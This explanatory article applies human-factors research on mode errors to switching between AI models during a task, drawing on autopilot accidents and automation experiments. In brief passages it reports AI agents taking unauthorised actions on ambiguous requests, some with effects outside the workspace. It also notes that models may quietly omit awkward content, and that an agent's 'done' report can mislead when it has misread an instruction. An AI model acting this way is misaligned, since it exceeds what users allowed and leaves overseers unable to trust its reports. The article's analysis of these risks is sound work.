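# Switching between AI models in the middle of a task, and the risk of mode errors

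## What a mode error is and how changing AI models can cause one

A mode is a state of a machine that determines what a given input or command will do. A mode error occurs when someone takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. For example, someone accidentally turns on caps lock and types a password, and the computer rejects it. Each keystroke would have been right if caps lock were off, as the typist believed. Dots hide the letters, so the typist may well try the same password again before checking the caps lock light.

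The idea of a mode error comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and is decades older than today's AI. It applies to AI now because people can change which AI system does a task before the task is finished, which is called a model switch. For example, a programmer can start a piece of work with one language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots, which writes text and can also operate software) and finish it with another. Software can also make the switch, sometimes without the user's approval. After a switch, the user types the same words into the same box, but a different system acts on them. The Pentagon's move from one language model to several is one reason the issue is pressing.

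### Norman's account

The psychologist Donald Norman developed the idea of a mode error around 1980 at the University of California, San Diego. *Errors in Human Performance* (Norman, 1980) divides human errors into mistakes, which happen up to the moment a person forms an intention, and slips, which happen afterward, when the intention was sound but the action went wrong. Norman suspected, against intuition, that skilled people make more slips than beginners.

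A year later, *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) sorted roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from a personal collection. The name "mode error" came from the text editors used at the time, which had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a writer tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode, which destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. Most of the mode errors in the collection involved computers, but the same pattern occurs elsewhere. For example, one person picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in."

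In all these cases, Norman argued, people intend something sensible and carry it out properly. They have misjudged the situation. (That makes the mode error an awkward member of the family. By the 1980 definitions a misjudged situation leads to a mistake, yet Norman listed mode errors among the slips in both works.)

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats the mode error as a joint breakdown between user and machine. It requires both a user who has lost track of the machine's configuration and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on that configuration. Norman's remedy, as *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises it, was for designers to provide feedback that makes the state of the system plain to the user.

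Feedback can fail because users don't check it. Norman watched people use an office copier and found that they checked its settings mostly when they wanted something unusual. For ordinary copies, they assumed the default settings were in place, often wrongly. If AI users behave the same way, they will check the model's name for unusual tasks and ignore it for routine ones. A display can also be wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open while its indicator showed it closed, because the indicator reflected the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. A menu has the same defect if it shows the model the user picked when another model wrote the answer.

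### What the person has to keep track of

Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in and what it will do next. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, include the machine's future behaviour in their definition and cite Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who extended the idea from text editors to automated systems such as the airliner cockpit. People now have a similar worry about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of what goes wrong between people and agents, lists "limited visibility" as one failure, in which users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do.

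Situation awareness is broader than knowing which mode a system is in. It means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what follows. For a pilot, that includes the weather and the terrain as well as the autopilot, so a pilot who knows the autopilot's mode can still lack situation awareness if they don't know where the nearby mountains are.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands, including the effort of managing the automation. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argues that staying aware takes attention and inference, so it should count toward the crew's workload. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people ran unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. Keeping track of which AI model is active draws on the same limited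 attention as the task itself.

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to rely on it where they shouldn't, while distrust falls short of them and leads people to reject help they could use. Lee and See also distinguish between trust that is tied to a particular function or mode, and shifts as conditions change, and trust or distrust of the system as a whole. When the model changes mid-task, someone who trusts "the assistant" as a whole will carry that trust over from the outgoing model, which did the first part of the task, to the receiving model, which hasn't yet shown that it deserves it.

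### Who makes the switch

Human-factors researchers distinguish between adaptable and adaptive automation. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), defines adaptable automation as automation whose level or type the operator changes, and adaptive automation as automation that changes its own level in response to events or to signs of the operator's state, such as heart activity or eye movements. Picking an AI model from a menu is an example of adaptable automation. A router, software that decides which model answers a request, is closer to adaptive automation, though it usually responds to the request rather than to the user's state.

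Adaptable automation gives another task to a pilot who may already have too many, as Vogl and colleagues point out. Adaptive automation removes that task, and it reliably lowered workload across the studies covered in *Teaming with Technology*. But the same work found that when the switching was opaque or badly timed, people lost trust in the system or focused their attention too narrowly.

A person who makes the switch will know about it for the first few minutes but may later forget it. Andre and Degani describe a drive on which Degani set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour on a rainy night. When the rain stopped and traffic sped up, Degani pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles. By the exit ramp, Degani had forgotten the cruise control, and nothing on the dashboard showed that it was still engaged. Degani lifted off the pedal to slow down, but when the speed fell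 just below 40, the cruise control accelerated the car into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

### What can change while the screen stays the same

First, changing models can change how the system interprets a command. *False Friends in the Shell* (2026) covers 112,710 responses from six language models to requests containing emoticons, faces made of punctuation that a model can misread as part of the instruction. Models made this mistake most often when asked to delete or clean up files, at rates from 14.8% for GLM, a Chinese model, to 18.6% for Anthropic's Claude.

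Vague commands raise a related problem. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents working with email, calendars and support tickets, many of the models took a plausible action when they should have asked what the user meant. The rate of violations reached 76.1% for ambiguous requests about linked records, such as a series of meetings. Stronger models did not necessarily ask more often. Models with similar numbers of unauthorised actions also differed in how many of those actions had effects outside the workspace, such as a stray reply to a customer. So a user who switches to a stronger model, or to one with the same score, may get a different result from a command like "sort out Thursday's meeting".

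Switching models also changes what the AI is good at and which errors to look out for. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) reports a test in which language models had to write the user's next message in a conversation. Models in the Qwen3.5 family mostly repeated the user's original prompt (78.5% of the time), while the gpt-oss models mostly restated the assistant's answer as though the user had written it (70.2%). The results show that the typical failure can differ between model families, though not how either family would fail at ordinary work such as bookkeeping. A reviewer who has spent a month learning one model's habits may therefore miss the errors of a model from another family.

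Models also differ in what they refuse to do. One model will analyze a sample of malicious code that another won't. Users can see an open refusal, but they may not notice when a model leaves the awkward part out of its answer.

Two equally capable models may have different tools and permissions. The request "Clean up this folder" is harmless when the model can only suggest changes, but riskier when the model receiving it has permission to delete files. Of the differences listed here, this is the closest to Norman's text editor example, in which the same words typed in a different mode destroy the manuscript.

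Finally, a switch can change what information the system has about the task. The receiving model may get the full record of the work so far, a summary, or only the latest message. Suppose the user said an hour ago that nobody should alter the March figures. The user remembers saying it, and the old conversation may still be on the screen, but the model now editing the spreadsheet may not have received the instruction.

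### Where the comparison is weak

A classic mode has fixed rules that someone can write down. Andre and Degani did this for the cruise control, and it took five states: off; on; on with a speed stored; engaged while the driver overrides it with the pedal; and actively holding the speed. They also set out what a person needs in order to predict such a machine:

1. a complete model of its states and of the transitions between them;
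2. a way to sense the events that trigger those transitions;
3. a way to keep track of the state it is in now.

The third was missing on the exit ramp, where the controls looked the same whether the system was merely on or was engaged and waiting. Even a driver who knew the rules perfectly could not have told from the controls what would happen next. A dashboard light showing the system's state would have solved the problem, because a driver who knows both the state and the rules can predict the behaviour.

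Knowing which language model is active doesn't let a user predict exactly how it will respond. No chart of states and transitions shows what a model will do with a given sentence, and the same model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. People only have rates of behavior, so a user who sees the model's name above every answer still learns only which rates apply. Different rates can also be hard to tell apart from experience. No user will notice the difference between the two rates of confusion over file deletion, 14.8% and 18.6%, because even a standard statistical test would need around 1,500 such requests to each model to distinguish them reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power).

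This weakness affects some differences between models more than others. Tools and permissions are rules that an organisation can write down and display, so the old theory applies to them almost unchanged. Software could also show whether the receiving model got the earlier conversation. Interpretation, competence and most refusals are matters of how often a model behaves a certain way, so a mode error there looks more like applying the wrong amount of care than pressing the wrong key.

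### An illustrative case: checking one output in ten

In this invented example, an operator uses a language model to fill in customs forms and checks one form in ten, chosen at random. A check always catches an error. The model makes an error on 2% of forms, so 100 forms contain 2 errors on average. The checks catch an average of 0.2 of these and miss 1.8.

Now the software switches to a model that errs on 10% of forms. The operator doesn't notice and goes on checking one in ten. Of the 10 errors in every 100 forms, the checks catch 1 and miss 9. Checking a tenth of the forms may have been sensible with the first model, but after the switch it lets through five times as many bad forms.

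The operator's checks would not reveal the switch quickly. Ten checked forms all come up clean 82% of the time with the first model and 35% of the time with the second. So after 100 forms from the worse model, ten of them checked, the operator has about a one in three chance of having seen no errors. Finding one bad form is also weak evidence of a switch, because ten checked forms from the better model include at least one bad form 18% of the time.

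An operator who notices the switch would still have to check 82 of every 100 forms to bring missed errors back down to 1.8 per 100. If the switch goes the other way, an operator who doesn't know that the 2% model has taken over wastes effort by continuing to check 82 forms, eight times as many as the old standard required.

### The case for choosing, and its price

Operators still have good reason to switch models. If a model that errs 2% of the time on customs forms is available, an operator should want to use it for those forms and be able to switch to another model that does the next task better. People also seem to keep track of a change better when they have a say in it. In a US Army experiment with 24 aviators, described in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared automation that took over a task by itself with automation that proposed the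 handoff and waited for the pilot. Pilots maintained a better understanding of the situation through the handoff when they made the decision. Those handoffs were between a person and a machine, so they are indirect evidence about switching between AI models.

Deciding also takes work, because the operator has to read, judge and answer each proposal. Vogl and colleagues warn that these small decisions can add up for a busy operator. More choice also doesn't always help people use automation better. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information about the automation they saw, and people used it no more accurately than with a fixed setting.

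Being able to switch models lets people choose one that suits the task, but they also have to keep track of which one they are using. For example, a lawyer who switches to a model that is better at reading contracts has to remember, an hour later, which model is answering the client's email.

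## Airline pilots and the modes of the autopilot

Modern airliners have a flight management system, a computer that helps pilots plan a flight and can fly most of it through the autopilot and automatic throttles. Pilots can type in a whole route, with altitudes and speeds, and let the system follow it. When air traffic control asks for an unplanned change, pilots can dial a single target, such as a new heading, into a panel and press the button for the mode that will follow it.

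The autopilot has many modes because there are many reasonable ways to fly. In one descent mode, the aircraft holds its airspeed and comes down at whatever rate results. In another, it holds a rate of descent, and the airspeed may drift. In a third, it follows a path the computer calculates from the route. Pilots of the Boeing 737-300 had at least five ways to change altitude. Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) put the total for a typical airliner at about 25 modes.

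### What surprised the pilots

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, describe three studies of how well pilots kept up with the autopilot's modes. In the first, they sent a survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking for cases in which the system had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how common surprises were, though it is useful for learning what kinds occurred.

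Fifty-four reports concerned entries that the computer rejected. Three slightly different versions of the software were in use at the time, and an altitude restriction typed in the format of one version could fail in another. The error message didn't help pilots find the right format. This is the survey's closest parallel to a switch between AI models, because pilots typed the same request into the same keyboard with different software behind it.

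Another 38 reports concerned the mode that computes its own descent path. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They didn't correct the planned altitude in the computer, so the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

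In 28 reports, the mode changed without a command from the pilots. Typically, a pilot had chosen a climb or descent too steep for the aircraft to keep its speed within limits, so the system switched to a mode that protects the airspeed. This is a sensible precaution, but the aircraft could suddenly climb or descend at a very different rate from the one the pilot had chosen.

In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews learn the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. They picked up the basics quickly, but late in training they still had trouble with mode changes they hadn't commanded and with choosing among several ways to do the same thing. Some could describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff but couldn't apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

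### The simulator experiment

The third study tested such gaps directly. Twenty volunteers each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as copilot and air traffic control. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

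The pilots had more trouble with unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles are still driving the engines toward takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic system, or the throttles will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it, though three of them realised their mistake when asked about it. One of the four who got it right thought the step was just standard procedure and didn't know what it was for.

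Pilots also struggled to predict what the system would do. Only five could name both of the main mode indications that appear during takeoff, and only five knew the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available. The experimenters asked how to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Three pilots knew all three ways and seven knew none. Another seven named at least one way that works and at least one that doesn't, which could waste seconds if they needed to avoid another aircraft.

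Later, the experimenters made the beam that guides the descent fail. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. The only sign of the failure was that some symbols had disappeared from it.

Much of this evidence comes from pilots' answers to questions, and they might do better or worse in a real emergency. Still, most of them flew the aircraft for a living, and some did not know they had gaps in their knowledge, including one who said afterward, "I never knew that I did not know this."

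Experience did help with choosing a mode. Near the ground, where it is a bad time to look down and type, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots joined a course using a quick mode on the panel, while five of the six trainees chose the mode that needed the keyboard. At 29,000 feet, where there was time to type, 11 of the experienced pilots programmed an unplanned descent into the computer. They had learned to match the mode to the situation, which is the intended benefit of having several modes.

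### The price of flexibility

Sarter and Woods argue that designers underestimate how much work this benefit creates for pilots. Software makes it easy to add modes, and each new one helps in some situation. But the pilot has to learn how every mode behaves and how it interacts with the others, decide which to use, and switch between them smoothly. The pilot also has to keep track of which mode is active and which targets it is set to reach, using indications scattered across several displays. Pilots have to do much of this work during climbs and descents, when they are already busy.

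Many pilots cope by sticking to a few familiar modes. This makes the job manageable, but it gives up some of the autopilot's flexibility and hides gaps in their knowledge until an unusual situation exposes them.

Modes that change by themselves increase the risk of mode errors. In a text editor, a user makes a mode error only by doing something, such as typing a word in the wrong mode. An autopilot can change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or a safety limit, so a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing.

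A small command can also have a large side effect. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after entering a mode called open descent. In this mode, the engines go to idle and the system ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. One of the three ways to enter it was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target and already levelling off. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact.

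Most of this argument applies to people who choose among AI models. The point about uncommanded changes applies when software picks the model, as it later did in chatbots with automatic routing. A pilot who loses track of the mode can still read the altitude from an instrument, whereas someone reading an AI model's summary of a long contract can check it only by opening the contract.

### Air Inter 148

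On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain in darkness and cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) traces the crash to a descent that began in the right place but was about four times as fast as it should have been.

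The A320's autopilot let pilots set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed. Both settings used the same knob and window, and a separate button some distance away switched between them. A descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3, and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33. The letters naming the mode were a third the size of the digits.

The captain changed the planned approach late, to avoid a delay. The controller then guided the aircraft by radar, but it ended up to one side of the approach track. So the crew began the descent while still correcting their heading, extending the flaps and preparing to land. The captain had announced a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in the briefing, but the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and it brought the aircraft down at 3,300 feet per minute.

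The two settings produce very different descents. At an approach speed of 140 knots over the ground, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet per minute. To descend at 3.3 degrees, it must lose 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet per minute, close to the investigators' figure of 800. At 3,300 feet per minute, the descent angle is arctan(3,300 ÷ 14,200), or about 13 degrees, and the aircraft loses about 1,400 feet per nautical mile instead of 350.

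Flight 148 was flying faster than that, at 190 knots, so its path was somewhat shallower, about 11 degrees. It hit the mountain about a minute after starting down.

People sometimes retell the accident as a proven mode error. An FAA-funded website that Rosenkrans cites, for example, presents mode confusion as the report's finding. The investigators were less sure. They drew up a tree of possible causes and pruned the branches that the evidence ruled out, a method that the French text from the accident-investigation bureau BEA sets out in detail. They could not establish the cause with any certainty, and three hypotheses survived:

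1. The crew believed they had selected angle mode, but had forgotten to switch or had pressed an identical button nearby. The investigators called this "quite probable".
2. The captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode but dialled 33 from memory of the briefing, without thinking about the units. They called this "quite probable" too.
3. The control panel malfunctioned. They considered this improbable.

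They did not rank either of the first two above the other. According to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism report, incident reports suggested that crews went some time without noticing this kind of mode error about once in every 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies about 14 cases. Over the same period, investigators knew of one control panel that had corrupted a pilot's setting.

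The difference between the first two hypotheses affects the choice of remedy. A larger mode label might have helped a captain who thought the autopilot was in angle mode, but it would have done little for one who knew the mode and dialled the wrong number. Showing the vertical speed in full, as 3300, could have helped in either case.

Whatever caused the descent, neither pilot noticed how fast the plane was descending. The vertical speed indicator turned amber and stayed at the end of its scale for about 40 seconds. The captain saw the airspeed rising and extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact, but apparently didn't ask why it was rising.

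Another display, the flight director, gave the pilots reason to think all was well. Its crossed bars, which show pilots where to steer, were centred because the aircraft was doing exactly what the panel commanded. An AI model's progress report can mislead in the same way. If the model has misunderstood an instruction, "done" means only that it has finished the task it thought it was given.

### What changed afterward

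Within a month, the French aviation authority warned airlines about confusing the two descent modes and asked them to check their procedures and their crews' knowledge. The captain had only 162 hours on the A320 and the copilot 61. From April 1992, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the aircraft. The investigators also recommended more training in teamwork and in the less common types of approach.

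The investigators also considered a ground proximity alarm, which Air Inter had chosen not to fit. In a simulation, it would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Pilots take five or six seconds to react and the aircraft needs five to seven more to stop descending, so the crew would have had time to avoid the crash if they had believed the alarm. The investigators doubted that the crew would have believed it if false alarms had been common on that approach. But in two similar incidents, such an alarm had alerted the crew that the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

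Design rules took longer to change. In 2006, US regulators, along with their European counterparts, amended their standard for these systems, which the US had last amended in 1964. Rosenkrans reports that manufacturers now had to consider known sources of confusion, including a single switch that sets several kinds of target, as the A320's knob did. Official guidance also recommended drawing attention to a newly engaged mode, for example by boxing or flashing its name for ten seconds.

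Highlighting a new mode is probably not enough to make pilots notice it. In 1992, the A320 already drew a box around a new mode for ten seconds. In 2004, Boeing researchers reported that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes even though a green box marked them. In a 1995 simulator experiment, 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path after uncommanded changes in the vertical mode, even though the display showed each change normally. In 2007, turbulence from another aircraft knocked a 737-700 out of the mode that was holding its heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

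Another remedy is for pilots to call out each mode change, so that someone has to read the display. Air Inter's procedures already required call-outs, but the crew of Flight 148 skipped many. The investigators saw signs that the habit weakened after training, which suggests that airlines can't rely on a procedure that seems unnecessary on almost every flight. People would probably also stop following an instruction to check the model's name before each request to an AI.

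These figures don't show whether the 2006 rule worked, since the experiments came before it and the rule governed the approval of new designs. A US government and industry group reported major improvements in design and training over the decade before, but it also said, based on incident reports, that crews were still having trouble with the automation. That is weak evidence about how much the remedies helped, because it doesn't compare the rate of mode errors before and after them.

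Boeing researchers also proposed reducing the number of modes to seven, each labelled with what the aircraft would do, such as "CLIMB". The design was a proposal, so it had no safety record. An office that cuts its menu of AI models from ten to two makes a similar trade-off. Its staff have less to keep track of, but they may lose the model that suits an unusual job.

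## Experiments on operators who turn automation on and off themselves

Airline pilots choose among modes while they are busy flying. Accident reports can't show how much effort it takes to choose, because a pilot who picks a mode also gets whatever help it provides. Laboratory experiments can separate the effort from the help, and researchers have used them to test whether people do better when they decide when automation takes over, or when software or a fixed schedule decides for them.

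In these experiments, people chose between manual and automatic control, or between levels of automation. None of them chose between AI models, so applying the results to that choice is an inference.

### The cost of deciding

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues report two experiments with a desktop program that simulates a pilot's work. Students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. At the same time, they switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to catch. They also tried to remember the readings on some other dials for a test after each of three 15-minute trials.

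In the second experiment, half of the students could press the space bar whenever they wanted the computer to do the tracking for 10 seconds. The researchers used a yoked design, pairing each of these students with another whose tracking became automatic at the same moments but who could not control when this happened.

Both students in a yoked pair get the same number of seconds of automation, so the amount of help can't explain a difference between them. If the researchers had instead compared students who could turn the automation on with students who tracked by hand throughout, the help might have hidden how much deciding when to use it hurt performance.

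The students in control did worse on the fuel task. Their average error score was 183, 43% higher than their partners' 128. They also rated their workload higher, at 73 out of 100 against 60. The two groups did not differ significantly on the tracking, the gauges or the memory test.

The timing of the help should have favoured the students in control, because they could call for it when they were struggling, while their partners got it when someone else was struggling. The experiment measured the net effect of control, and the harm from having to decide when to call for help outweighed the benefit of better timing.

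Most of that disadvantage probably came from watching for the right moment to press the key rather than from pressing it. Most of the students who controlled the automation used it only about 7% of the time, pressing the key roughly 19 times in 45 minutes. Bailey and colleagues argue that monitoring their own performance had become an extra task for these students.

Students who pressed more often also tracked less accurately and reported higher workload. The number of presses accounted for 69% of the variation in tracking error, though the analysis seems to treat each student's three trials as independent evidence, which overstates its certainty. The researchers suggest that calling for automation distracted students from tracking, but they had told students to press when they felt their performance slipping, so students who tracked poorly had more reason to press. The yoked comparison avoids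 this problem, so it is better evidence that deciding when to use automation adds a burden.

In the first experiment, nobody decided when to switch the tracking task. Software read students' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and switched the task according to how engaged they seemed. Each of these students had a yoked partner. Across the two experiments, the three groups that never had to decide gave average workload ratings of 59, 63 and 60, while the group with the space bar gave an average above 70.

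Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the students with the brain-based system and those with the space bar. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports that the brain-based group was more aware of the dials. This comparison is weaker than the yoked one because the groups came from different experiments and got automation on different schedules.

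Much other research that favours adaptive automation doesn't show who should turn it on and off. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had people supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot. Software identified targets for them either all the time or only when they were missing changes on a map. They noticed more changes and reported less workload when the software helped only as needed, but they couldn't turn it on themselves.

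The benefit of good timing can be hard to show. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared automation that changed level in response to the operator's performance with automation that changed level as time passed. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but the first group had significantly more changes of level, so the researchers recommended repeating the comparison with a yoked design.

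### The Army's test with aviators

In the US Army experiment, 24 aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours used a desktop program similar to the one Bailey's students used. It had four tasks: responding to warning lights, tuning radios, tracking a target and managing fuel. Bailey's students had to notice for themselves that they needed help, but here software estimated the pilots' workload from the tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the software picked the task whose automation would relieve them most.

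In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red to suggest handing over a task, or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the software made the change and the pilot couldn't overrule it. In half of the sessions, Vogl and colleagues also included a panel that showed the workload estimate and the thresholds that triggered a change. In the other half, pilots saw only the switches. Each pilot completed a ten-minute session under each of the four combinations.

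The averages were as follows. Awareness scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Forced, no panel | Voluntary, no panel | Forced, panel | Voluntary, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Noticing the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
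| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Giving pilots the decision did not significantly change their workload, either in their own ratings or in an analysis that combined ten measures. Bailey's students, by contrast, showed a 13-point gap. One likely reason for the difference is that answering a suggestion takes less effort than constantly checking whether you need help.

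Pilots who decided for themselves showed better understanding with or without the panel. To measure understanding, the researchers froze the program and asked questions such as which tasks had been automated during the previous round. This is close to a test of mode awareness, but it favors pilots who worked the switches, since they only had to remember what they had done. That advantage is still a real benefit of having the choice, because an operator who remembers making a change has the knowledge that prevents a mode error.

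The same pilots were slightly worse at noticing the current state of things, such as which warning lights were on. The difference was statistically significant and fits the idea that decisions use up attention. Scores on the radio task were much higher in the voluntary sessions, but scores on the other three tasks did not differ significantly.

Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust. Their evidence is mostly that pilots spent less time looking at the fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over. Pilots' answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Looking less at an automated task shows more reliance, but not necessarily calibrated trust. The software was designed to score only about 80% on most tasks, and the researchers didn't report whether pilots looked away at the right times.

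The results for the panel are harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it raised workload, made multitasking less efficient and left pilots less able to anticipate events, and they recommend hiding it during demanding phases of flight. But the averages show higher multitasking efficiency and much better anticipation with the panel than without it. The researchers may have introduced an error when they reversed the sign of several measures so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is a poor reason to hide information from operators.

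In an older experiment, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003), 40 novices did a simulated air traffic control task. They too performed significantly better while the automation was on if the computer had suggested it than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a burden when the automation helped with analysis and decisions, but found no evidence of this.

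### The case for delegating

In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman argued that deciding is worth the effort, and proposed that people delegate to automation as a supervisor delegates to a subordinate. A supervisor can give a capable subordinate just a goal, a goal with some limits, or a detailed plan. They wanted operators to have the same options, including ready-made "plays", like a sports team's, that an operator can call quickly and then adjust.

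They accepted that delegating takes work, but an operator who has given an instruction at least knows what they asked for. They argued that automation becomes harder to predict as it makes more of its own decisions, so the effort an operator saves at first may later go into working out what the system is doing.

*Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, a 2022 article by Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, favours letting the operator choose the level of automation. Some of its evidence comes from the laboratory's own work on drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a prototype in which an operator could fly a drone by hand, call a play by voice, or use controls in between. Nineteen drone operators gave it favourable ratings. With one of the intermediate controls, people drew a drone's future path, typically in less than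 a minute. The researchers estimated that this would take 90% less attention than flying the path by hand. These studies show that delegation can be convenient, but neither compared the prototype with software that chose the level itself.

In 2012, Kidwell and colleagues had students supervise several simulated drones with three levels of automation available. In some trials the students changed the level themselves, and in others the system changed it according to their performance. According to *Adaptive Automation*, O'Hara and Higgins's 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the students performed better and felt more confident when they changed the level themselves, but their workload was higher.

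Ruff and Calhoun give a more modest account of what appears to be the same experiment. When people controlled the level of automation, they were slightly better at detecting changes but took slightly longer to analyse images, the task whose automation they were managing. Choosing the level may have kept them more alert overall while slowing their image analysis.

The choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted people tended to pick the highest level, in which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people tended to pick a level that required their consent. People who control the automation may therefore not match it to the task.

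O'Hara and Higgins also review a 2013 experiment by Li and colleagues in which students moved a simulated robot arm with help from automation. In one arrangement, either the student or the software could change the level of help, and the student could override the software. This generally led to better performance and lower workload than the alternatives, which included letting only the student or only the software change the level. The students preferred the changes they made themselves, and unexpected changes by the software sometimes confused them.

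Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, in work summarised in *Teaming with Technology*, found that operators who controlled the automation managed the system more actively and were more confident than those whose automation changed by itself, but did not clearly perform better. Automation changes triggered by poor performance sometimes increased operators' workload, fatigue and anxiety.

These results support giving operators a say in changes to the automation, but they don't show that operators should have to start every one. Performance improved most clearly when people responded to suggestions or shared control with the software.

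### When an aid isn't worth switching on

Bailey and colleagues describe their students' infrequent use of the space bar as an overwhelming preference for manual control, but it could also have been a sensible choice.

Alex Kirlik defended such behaviour in a 1993 paper subtitled "Why an 'Aid' Can (and Should) Go Unused". Kirlik built a mathematical model of an operator who has several tasks and can hand one of them to an aid, such as an autopilot. The aid removes some work but adds the work of setting it up, engaging it and disengaging it. Kirlik calculated the operator's best strategy under different conditions and found that sometimes the best strategy was to ignore the aid.

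A simplified version shows why. Suppose an aid frees a fraction *s* of a person's attention for *T* seconds, and that engaging and disengaging it takes *c* seconds of full attention. Using it is worthwhile only if

*s* × *T* > *c*.

If tracking took 40% of a student's attention (an invented figure), 10 seconds of automation would save 4 seconds of attention. A student who needed 5 seconds to notice the problem, decide, press the key and get ready to take the joystick back would do better to keep tracking by hand. If the automation lasted a minute, it would save 24 seconds of attention, while switching would still take 5.

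The 10-second limit may therefore have made choosing look worse than it usually is. Bailey and colleagues took that figure from the average length of an automated period in their brain-based experiment. They acknowledge that a longer period, or one the operator could set, might have worked better with the space bar.

Designers can also change *c*. O'Hara and Higgins warn that operators may stop using automation if its controls are cumbersome. Low use is therefore hard to interpret, because operators may distrust the automation, not need it, or find that it takes too many steps to turn on.

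### Why the results differ

The experiments used different tasks, people and kinds of automation, so no single factor explains all of their results. Several differences probably matter, and most of them affect either how much effort deciding takes or how much the person gains from it.

A busy operator has the most to gain from help and the least attention to spare for arranging it. In a 2007 experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, described in a review by O'Hara and Higgins, students played the video game Tetris with and without a display that showed where each block would land. Switching the display on or off during a game disrupted their play. At the hardest setting, they did better when the help came on than when it went off, but at the easiest setting the reverse was true. In another study in the same review, by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, changes in automation hurt performance when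 people were already very busy. Neither experiment let people time the changes themselves, so both show the effect of the change but not of having to decide when to make it. Someone who chooses to make a change under heavy load may be hindered by both the decision and the change.

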